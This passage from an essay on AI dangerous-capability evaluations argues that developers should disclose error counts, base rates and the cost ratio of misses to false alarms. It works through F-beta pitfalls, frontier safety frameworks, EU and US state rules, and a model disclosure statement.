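| **No dioxin** | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| **Middle dose** | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| **Highest dose** | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

Rats given the middle dose of dioxin had tumours more often than rats given none. The difference was 30 percentage points in the 1978 count, 35 in the 1980 count and 16 in the 1990 count. The different results don't prove that anyone was biased, since pathologists had adopted new categories for liver growths in the 1980s. But even with the new categories, the seven pathologists who did the last count disagreed and had to vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their count.

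A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Calling them all cancers may instead make companies pay for unnecessary controls. The usual remedy is to hide which animals received which dose, so that any bias affects all groups equally. That didn't fully work here, because the higher doses also visibly damaged the liver, and most of the doubtful growths were in those groups. Douglas concludes that scientists may consider how bad an error would be when the evidence is unclear, but may not treat wanting a result to be true as a reason to believe it.

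AI evaluators make similar choices when they label reference models, decide which outputs count as harmful, and decide when to stop trying to draw out more ability. Screen A missed one of ten dangerous reference models, an observed miss rate of 10%. If that model was borderline and the evaluator had labelled it harmless, the rate would have been zero. Readers could not tell from the published rate alone that it depended on one label.

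### What this means for each kind of report

An evaluator who publishes only an F-beta score makes the value judgement that Rudner described, but makes it badly, because the implied cost ratio changes with the score. Rudner warned that scientists who make such decisions unconsciously leave part of their method "scientifically out of control". Jeffrey would add that one score can't suit both a developer choosing a cheap classifier and a developer considering a long delay.

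Publishing an expected cost with the ratio used to calculate it largely meets Rudner's demand that scientists be precise about their value judgements. It answers Jeffrey's objection only if readers can substitute their own ratio. Jeffrey allowed scientists to make a separate decision for each use, so an evaluator could also calculate one expected cost with the developer's ratio and another with the regulator's.

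Reporting only error rates comes closest to what Jeffrey wanted, but someone still has to supply a base rate to turn them into the probability that a particular model is dangerous. Douglas's argument also applies fully to error rates, since the labels and the choice of when to stop testing affect every rate. An evaluator can partly address this by labelling the borderline cases both ways and publishing both results.

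Decision-makers may also insist on a verdict. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Advisers have to put their results into a form that policy makers can use, and Steele thinks they can't do so without value judgements. An evaluator who has to report an uncertain result as "above the threshold" or "below the threshold" faces an acute version of this problem.

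It seems right for the decision-maker, rather than the evaluator, to make the final judgment about how to weigh errors. But the evaluator's work still seems to depend on values, because evaluators need to know before they start which error the decision-maker fears more.

### What developers' decisions reveal

At present developers mostly make this choice themselves, and they seldom express it as a cost ratio. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the companies stated how much risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability, or documented how it had arrived at its tolerance. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of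 dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that states no risk tolerance still implies one through the protections it chooses. They recommend adding safety margins to thresholds because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. A margin makes misses rarer and false alarms more common, so choosing its size also implies a judgment about the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm.

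Anthropic applied such a margin in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Under its policy, a model crossed a capability threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some related tests. Some outside testers also found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it added classifiers to block help with biological weapons and stronger security against theft of the model.

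Under the policy at the time, Anthropic had to use the stronger protections unless it determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. In effect, the company assumed that a model near the threshold was dangerous until evidence showed otherwise. It had released Sonnet 3.7 without these protections after concluding that the model was far enough below the threshold.

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of this and called the decision precautionary. It gave the same reason for treating its next model, gpt-5-thinking, as High. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff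 member who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision about ChatGPT agent in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers.

Such a decision reveals something about the developer's cost ratio. By the 1/(1 + r) rule, a developer that restricts a model with a probability p of being dangerous must believe that:

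r ≥ (1 − p) / p

If the developer adds the extra protections at a probability of 5%, its cost ratio is at least 0.95/0.05 = 19. If it adds them at 1%, the ratio is at least 99. A decision to release a model without them sets an upper limit on the ratio in the same way. For instance, if Anthropic had put the probability at 1% for Sonnet 3.7 and 5% for Opus 4, and the costs had been the same both times, its cost ratio would have been between 19 and 99.

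Those probabilities are invented, because neither company published one. "Could not rule out" might mean a probability of 1% or 40%. At 40% the formula gives a cost ratio of only 1.5, so a developer can describe a decision as precautionary and still assign a fairly low cost to a miss.

The costs also differed between the two cases. After Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to prepare the protections early, partly because it expected to need practice with them. Using them on Opus 4 would therefore benefit the company even if the model was harmless, which lowered the cost of a false alarm. The ratio of 19 also depends on the precaution taken. A company that adds a classifier at a probability of 5% hasn't shown that it would delay a release for a year at the same probability.

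OpenAI's pause on Astra in August 2026 also came before the company had determined that the model met the threshold. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which suggests that it considered a delay for everyone worse than many false alarms for biologists. The decision reveals little about how Anthropic weighed either against a miss.

### Risk thresholds or capability thresholds?

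A developer could make the judgement explicit by stating how much risk it will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold. For example, a developer might require that a release not raise the yearly probability of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries have long had such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

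Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A developer or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. Experts would then trace how a capability could lead to harm, estimate the likelihood of each step, and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Without the first step, a company might set its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons at very different levels of risk without noticing. It might also look at a finished risk estimate and decide that the risk is acceptable, however high it is.

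A risk threshold implies a cost ratio too. Suppose a regulator accepts at most 10 expected deaths a year from a release, and a dangerous model without safeguards would cause 1,000. A developer could then release a model without safeguards only if it had at most a 1% chance of being dangerous, which is the same limit that a cost ratio of 99 implies. If the regulator accepted only one expected death a year, the limit would be 0.1% and the ratio 999.

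The ratio in this example is the same whether the precaution is a cheap classifier or a year's delay, so a fixed limit on risk can be too strict for one and too lax for the other. Koessler and colleagues would consider benefits and the costs of precautions when setting the limit. They also describe a common system with two limits, in which risk above the higher limit is unacceptable. Between the limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they were worth. This rule resembles a cost ratio that deliberately favours safety.

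The main argument against relying on risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks well. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, and would rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. They also worry that a risk threshold would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask different experts about different steps of an attack, so that no single expert can steer the final estimate.

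Gekker and colleagues also prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds. They want a threshold that is reasonably easy to measure, is closely tied to a specific threat, and lets experts agree on whether a model has crossed it. Experts would find it harder to agree on a risk estimate, because they can disagree about attackers and defences even when they agree about the model.

Existing capability thresholds are often vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help would count as meaningful. Anthropic needed more time to determine whether Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, and OpenAI had the same difficulty with ChatGPT agent. A clearer threshold would have helped, but both companies would still have had to decide how much uncertainty to accept, which depends on the costs of missing a dangerous capability and of raising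 a false alarm.

### Setting error rates before testing

The EPA handles this problem with its data quality objectives process, which it uses to plan sampling of soil, water or waste. The people who will make the decision meet the statisticians and field staff before anyone collects a sample. Together they define the decision, such as whether to clean up a site, and the level of contamination that would trigger action. They consider the consequences of each error, such as families living on contaminated soil or the agency paying to remove clean soil. The decision-makers then set the highest probability of each error that they will tolerate, and the statisticians work out how many samples this requires.

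The planners also choose which condition to assume unless the data show otherwise, usually the one that would be more harmful to dismiss wrongly. If they assume contamination, the samples have to show that the site is clean. They mark out a "gray region" close to the trigger level, where they accept higher error rates because an error there does little harm and would take a great many samples to avoid. Under the agency's guidance, both error rates start at 1%, and the planners can relax them after considering the consequences and the cost of sampling.

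For AI, a regulator might decide that a screen should miss at most 5% of models well above a capability threshold and wrongly flag at most 20% of those well below it. To show with 95% confidence that the screen meets the 5% limit, the evaluator would need to test it on 59 dangerous reference models without a miss. Nobody is likely to have that many, but the regulator would learn this before the test and could require another kind of evidence or an inexpensive safeguard on every model. Evaluators would also know in advance which way to decide borderline labels, which answers part of Douglas's concern.

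AI evaluators can't copy the procedure exactly. The EPA can usually collect more soil if the first samples are inconclusive, and soil doesn't behave differently when tested, as a model might. Like a fixed maximum miss rate, tolerable error rates also ignore the base rate. At a base rate of 10%, a screen that just met both limits would miss 5 dangerous models and wrongly flag 180 harmless ones of every 1,000 models screened, or 36 false alarms for each miss. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio would be about 4,000 to 1. A regulator might accept the first ratio but reject the second, so it should see both before setting the limits.

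### Weighing the candidates

Evaluators know the most about how a test can go wrong and which labels are doubtful, so they are well placed to explain what follows from a given cost ratio. But they are poorly placed to choose the ratio, because they have no special authority to decide how many delayed medicines are as bad as an epidemic, and they may depend on the developer for access or income.

Developers know what their safeguards cost and can act quickly, but they have the clearest conflict of interest. In the earlier calculation of who bears which cost, a developer's own ratio could be about 2 when society's is 58. Competition can lower the developer's ratio further. Stelling and colleagues found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had allowed themselves to judge their safeguards against what competitors do. This is partly reasonable, since a miss adds less harm if an equally dangerous model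 is already available. But Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, especially when the harm would fall on people outside the company. Regulators also have intelligence about possible attackers that companies lack, although companies know more about their own models. A regulator would need access to the models and enough expertise to check a developer's estimates.

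Giving the choice to regulators wouldn't produce one obvious answer. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Regulators also differ in how much weight they give to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident with 1,000 deaths is 10,000 times as strict as the limit for one with 10 deaths, although only 100 times as many people would die. Each death in the larger accident therefore counts 100 times as much. If an AI regulator weighted deaths in epidemics the same way, its cost ratio would be far higher than one based on expected deaths.

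The cost ratio combines factual estimates, such as the probability of an attack, with value judgments, such as how to compare deaths from misuse with deaths from delayed medicines. Most people can't estimate how much a model would help someone make a virus, but experts can supply the estimates. The public has the best claim to make the value judgments, and US nuclear regulators have consulted it about their safety goals. A consultation or citizens' panel can consider these judgments, including whether deaths abroad count as much as deaths at home. Consulting the public before each release would be too slow, but its answers could stay in force for years while the estimates changed.

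A regulator should probably set a cost ratio for each kind of danger and precaution, using values it has discussed with the public and estimates that outside experts have checked. It would give evaluators the ratios and the tolerable error rates before testing. Where no regulator does this, Koessler and colleagues think companies should at least set their own risk thresholds, and a company could publish a cost ratio in the same way.

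## How to disclose the choice

A published cost ratio is useful only if readers can see how it affected the decision. If a developer says it uses screen A because A performed well, readers can't tell whether the developer worries a lot about misses or never considered the false alarms. Most of what readers need is easy to publish, because the evaluator already has the counts.

### What to report

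A report should state nine things:

1. The unit scored, such as a prompt, a response or a whole model. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. As Kaur points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, readers therefore can't work out what share of the responses were harmful, which is the rate users would experience.
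2. The raw counts of correct alarms, misses, false alarms and true negatives. One miss in 10 and 100 misses in 1,000 are both 10%, but the first is much weaker evidence. A report that compares two screens should also say which reference models each one got wrong, so that readers can judge whether the difference is due to chance.
3. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate, each with a confidence interval. If some reference models were hard to label, the report should say how the rates change with the opposite labels.
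4. The base rate in the test set and the base rate the developer assumes in use (or, for a single model, the probability that it is dangerous). Readers need the first to interpret precision or an F-beta score, and the second to calculate expected cost.
5. The cost ratio or range of ratios, where it came from, and what precaution a false alarm would trigger. Readers can't judge whether a ratio is reasonable without knowing the precaution.
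6. The break-even cost ratio against each alternative. Readers who reject the developer's ratio can then check whether their own would lead to a different choice.
7. The expected cost as a share of the cost of the better blind policy. Without this comparison, readers may not notice that the developer would do better to ignore the evaluation.
8. Who chose the base rate and the cost ratio, and when. A developer's own ratio can be far below society's, and anyone who has already seen the results can pick values that favour a particular screen.
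9. What result would have changed the decision. If no result would have, the developer didn't need the evaluation to decide.

NIST has long published its costs and base rates before its speaker-recognition evaluations, so at least that part is practical.

### What existing templates leave out

Kaur's reporting template comes closest to this list. It has 22 fields and covers tests in which a model produced nothing harmful. Its fields include the cost ratio (which Kaur calls the loss ratio), the prior odds that the model is dangerous, and how often the test succeeds against dangerous and acceptable models. In the last field, the developer says whether the harm may be too rare for any affordable test to detect. If so, Kaur wants the developer to name the other evidence it relies on, rather than run a larger test.

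The template has no field for who chose the cost ratio or why, so a developer could enter whatever number made its test large enough. It has no field for a break-even ratio either, but readers can calculate one from the other fields. With 520 prompts, a harm rate of 1 in 100 and even prior odds, a clean result justifies release only if r is at most about 14.

Kaur also looked at nine public disclosures by AI developers. Across the nine, only one harm rate came with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

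McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a broader standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria cover matters such as who graded the answers, how testers drew out the model's abilities and how uncertain the scores are. For full credit, a developer must say which scores would rule a capability in or out, whether it set those scores before the test, and what evidence would have overturned its conclusion.

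In one of STREAM's examples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting, and that a higher score would warrant further testing. Readers then know how the developer would interpret any score, but not the test's miss rate, which is how often a model with the skill would score below 60%. STREAM doesn't include the miss rate among the things to report.

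| | Kaur's template | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit scored** | Yes | Yes |
| **Raw counts** | Yes | Number of test items and summary scores |
| **Error rates with intervals** | Rates, but no intervals for them | No, only intervals for the model's scores |
| **Test and assumed base rates** | Prior odds only | No |
| **Cost ratio and its source** | Ratio only | No |
| **Break-even ratio** | No | No |
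| **Blind-policy comparison** | No | No |
| **Who chose the values, and when** | No | When, for the score thresholds |
| **What would have changed the decision** | As a threshold for the strength of evidence | Yes |

When STREAM was published, model reports did not yet fully meet even the parts of it that overlap with the list. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared STREAM with three unusually detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

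They also found a case where the format of a test hid an improvement. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that the newer model was no more capable at virology.

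*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. It lists ten assumptions, including that testers have considered every route to harm, that the test tasks are a good substitute for the dangerous ones, and that testers have drawn out the model's full ability. It also proposes that regulators halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions, though it acknowledges that many of them can't currently be justified.

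Their ten assumptions include none of the nine items above. But they would also halt development when a system has a "sufficiently high probability of being dangerous", and what counts as sufficient depends on the cost ratio. By their own argument, developers should therefore declare the ratio. Justifying it is harder, because it rests partly on value judgements that experts can't check. For that part, developers can only say whose judgement they used and how they obtained it.

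Many people who use F-beta will look for advice on β. Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) offer some in *Metrics Reloaded*, a guide to choosing metrics for biomedical images that they developed with a large group of experts. They note that most people set β to 1, and suggest a higher value for anyone who wants to penalise misses more. In their advice on β, they don't explain how to derive it from a cost ratio or ask users to give a reason for their choice.

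Someone who knows the cost ratio and wants to base decisions on it would never reach that advice, because Maier-Hein and colleagues direct such people to expected cost or net benefit. For classifying whole images, they recommend F-beta only if the test set has the same base rate as the population of interest. (Ferrer is one of the guide's many authors, so its support for expected cost isn't entirely independent.)

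They also complain about comparing a classifier with a blind policy. In one of their examples, a classifier catches 100 of 101 positive cases and raises 100 false alarms among 10,100 negative ones. Its normalised expected cost is 1, the same as for flagging nothing, and they call this assessment overly strict. But the result depends on counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is ten times as bad, the normalised cost is 0.11. A report should therefore always state the cost ratio when it compares a classifier with a blind policy.

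### What the rules require

As of December 2026, developers of the most advanced models face disclosure rules in the European Union and several American states. The main duties described here do not require developers to state an evaluation's error rates or a cost ratio.

The EU's rules are the most detailed. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, developers can follow a voluntary code to comply with the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, or show compliance another way. The European Commission has been able to enforce those requirements since August 2, 2026.

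Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer has to send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. The developer must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a label such as "moderate" can be enough. One of the code's more precise suggested formats combines a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. A developer that used this format would have much of what it needs to estimate the cost of a miss. The code's measures on estimating and accepting risk don't call for the cost of a false alarm.

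The developer also has to apply a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This comes close to requiring a miss rate, but the developer doesn't have to state one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities. Developers must therefore try to reduce misses, but they don't have to measure how many remain.

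The code has stronger requirements for explaining decisions. The report to the AI Office must justify the decision to proceed, explain how the developer made it, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A developer could meet this last requirement by stating what test result would have changed its decision.

American state laws say less about how to report an evaluation. The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, compares three of them:

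- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, protections for whistleblowers, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
- Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the start of 2027. It also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

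If a developer stated its cost ratio and tolerable error rates in its framework, an auditor could check whether it had kept to them. Incident reports may also help regulators count misses, because an incident might involve a model that had passed its evaluation. They won't help count false alarms, because delaying a harmless model causes no incident.

### What to withhold, and who can check it

Some details of an evaluation would help attackers, such as questions about particular pathogens, the model's best answers and the methods testers used to get around its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. A developer that does this loses no credit under STREAM for the omission.

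Few of the nine items are sensitive in this way. An attacker learns little from a base rate or a cost ratio. A list of the dangerous models that a screen missed is riskier to publish, because someone could study what those models have in common. The developer could give that list to the independent body and publish only the totals.

Lawyers may object to publishing the cost ratio more than security staff do. By the 1/(1 + r) rule, a developer that publishes a ratio of 50 has said in writing that it would release a model with almost a 2% chance of being dangerous. A plaintiff could quote this after an attack. A developer that keeps the ratio secret takes the same risk but leaves less evidence. This is another reason for a regulator to set the ratio, since the developer could then say it had followed the rules.

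A developer that won't publish its cost ratio before a test can still prove later that the ratio didn't change. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, mentions publishing a hash of a private plan. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document, and any change to the document produces a different string. The developer publishes the hash before testing and releases the plan afterwards, so anyone can check that the two match. The plan should also contain random text. Otherwise, an outsider who knew the wording could try every plausible cost ratio until one produced the published hash.

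Outside evaluators with access to a developer's internal records could check much more. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

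If their agreements cover the relevant records, these assessors could compare the published counts with the test logs and confirm when the developer chose its cost ratio. They could also look for unreported evaluations, which *Evaluation Cards* asks developers to disclose. They can check that the developer used the same cost ratio to choose a screen and to decide on a release, but they can't verify that the ratio is correct or do much about a shortage of dangerous reference models.

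A developer with the right to redact could treat its cost ratio as confidential, which would defeat the purpose of disclosure. It could avoid the suspicion that it might do so by agreeing in advance never to redact error rates, base rates or cost ratios.

The EU code also gives outside evaluators some protection. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that signatories must have independent experts assess a model for systemic risk, unless they have shown that it is about as safe as an existing one or can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. If outside evaluators test a model already on the market, the code bars the developer from delaying publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. It allows longer delays only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

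### Warning signs

Readers should be wary of a β or a cost ratio if the report doesn't say when it was chosen. Screen B scores higher on F2 and screen A scores higher on F3, so someone who has seen the counts can rank either screen first by choosing a conventional β. If the report includes the counts, readers can recalculate the ranking in a minute.

An F-beta score without precision and recall hides which errors an evaluation makes. These four screens, tested on a reference set with 10 dangerous models, all have an F2 of 0.67:

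| Misses | False alarms | F2 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.67 | 25 |
| 1 | 18 | 0.67 | 38 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.67 | 52 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.67 | 65 |

The second row is screen A. A developer that reported only the F2 score could have any of the four screens, and the last has an expected cost more than two and a half times that of the first.

Comparisons between test sets with different base rates can be even more misleading. Ferrer gives the score of a policy that flags everything, where P is the base rate:

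Fβ = (1 + β²)P / (β²P + 1)

This policy, which involves no testing, has an F2 of 0.36 at a base rate of 10%. If half of the models are dangerous, its F2 is 0.83, which is higher than screen A's 0.67 on the original reference set. With the same error rates, screen A's own F2 would be 0.88 if half of the models were dangerous and 0.02 if one in a thousand were.

### If a report keeps F-beta

A team may have to report F-beta because a leaderboard or a journal expects it. It should then also give β, precision, recall, and the numbers of dangerous and harmless cases in the test set. Readers can recover the errors in three steps:

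1. True positives = recall × number of dangerous cases
2. Misses = number of dangerous cases − true positives
3. False alarms = true positives × (1/precision − 1)

Ten of the reference models are dangerous. Screen A has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.33, so it produces 9 true positives, 1 miss and, after rounding, 18 false alarms. Screen B has a recall and precision of 0.70, so it produces 7 true positives, 3 misses and 3 false alarms. These counts are enough to calculate the break-even ratio of 7.5.

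To apply a different base rate, readers also need the false-alarm rates, which is why the report should give the number of harmless cases.

Readers can sometimes manage with less. If a report gives Fβ and recall but leaves out precision, they can calculate it:

Precision = Fβ × recall / ((1 + β²) × recall − β² × Fβ)

An F2 of 0.67 and a recall of 0.90 give a precision of 0.33, which matches screen A. If the report leaves out the number of dangerous cases, readers can still find the break-even ratio between two screens tested on the same set, because that number cancels out. But they can't calculate a confidence interval without knowing whether the ratio comes from 10 dangerous cases or 10,000. If the score is an average over several datasets, they can't recover anything unless the report gives the results for each one.

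The report should also state the cost ratio that the score implies, which is about 6.4 for screen A's F2. A developer that believes a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm would then have to explain why it uses F2.

### A model statement

A complete disclosure can be short. In this invented example, a developer uses screen A to decide which models to delay, and expects fewer dangerous models in use than in its reference set:

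> We used screen A to decide which models to delay. The unit is one model. Of 100 reference models, A missed 1 of 10 dangerous ones (10%; 95% interval 0.3–45%) and flagged 18 of 90 harmless ones (20%; 12–30%). In the reference set, 10% of models are dangerous, but we assume that 5% of new models are, which is our forecasters' median estimate. We count a miss as 50 false alarms, from a range of 20 to 100 that our regulator set after public consultation. Our board adopted both values on 2 March, before testing began on 6 April. A has a lower expected cost than screen B if a miss counts as more than 16 false alarms, and a lower expected cost than delaying every model if a miss counts as fewer than 152. Delaying every model is the best policy that doesn't use a screen, and A's expected cost is 46% of that policy's. If A had missed three dangerous models, we would have chosen B. An outside assessor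 checked the counts and dates. We withheld only the test questions.

The regulator's whole range lies between the two break-even ratios, 16 and 152. Readers who accept the range, the base rate and the measured error rates should therefore agree that A is the best of the options, even if they would have picked a different ratio within the range. The miss rate is the weak point, because at a cost ratio of 50, delaying every model would have a lower expected cost than using A if A's true miss rate were above about 30%, and the published interval goes up to 45%.
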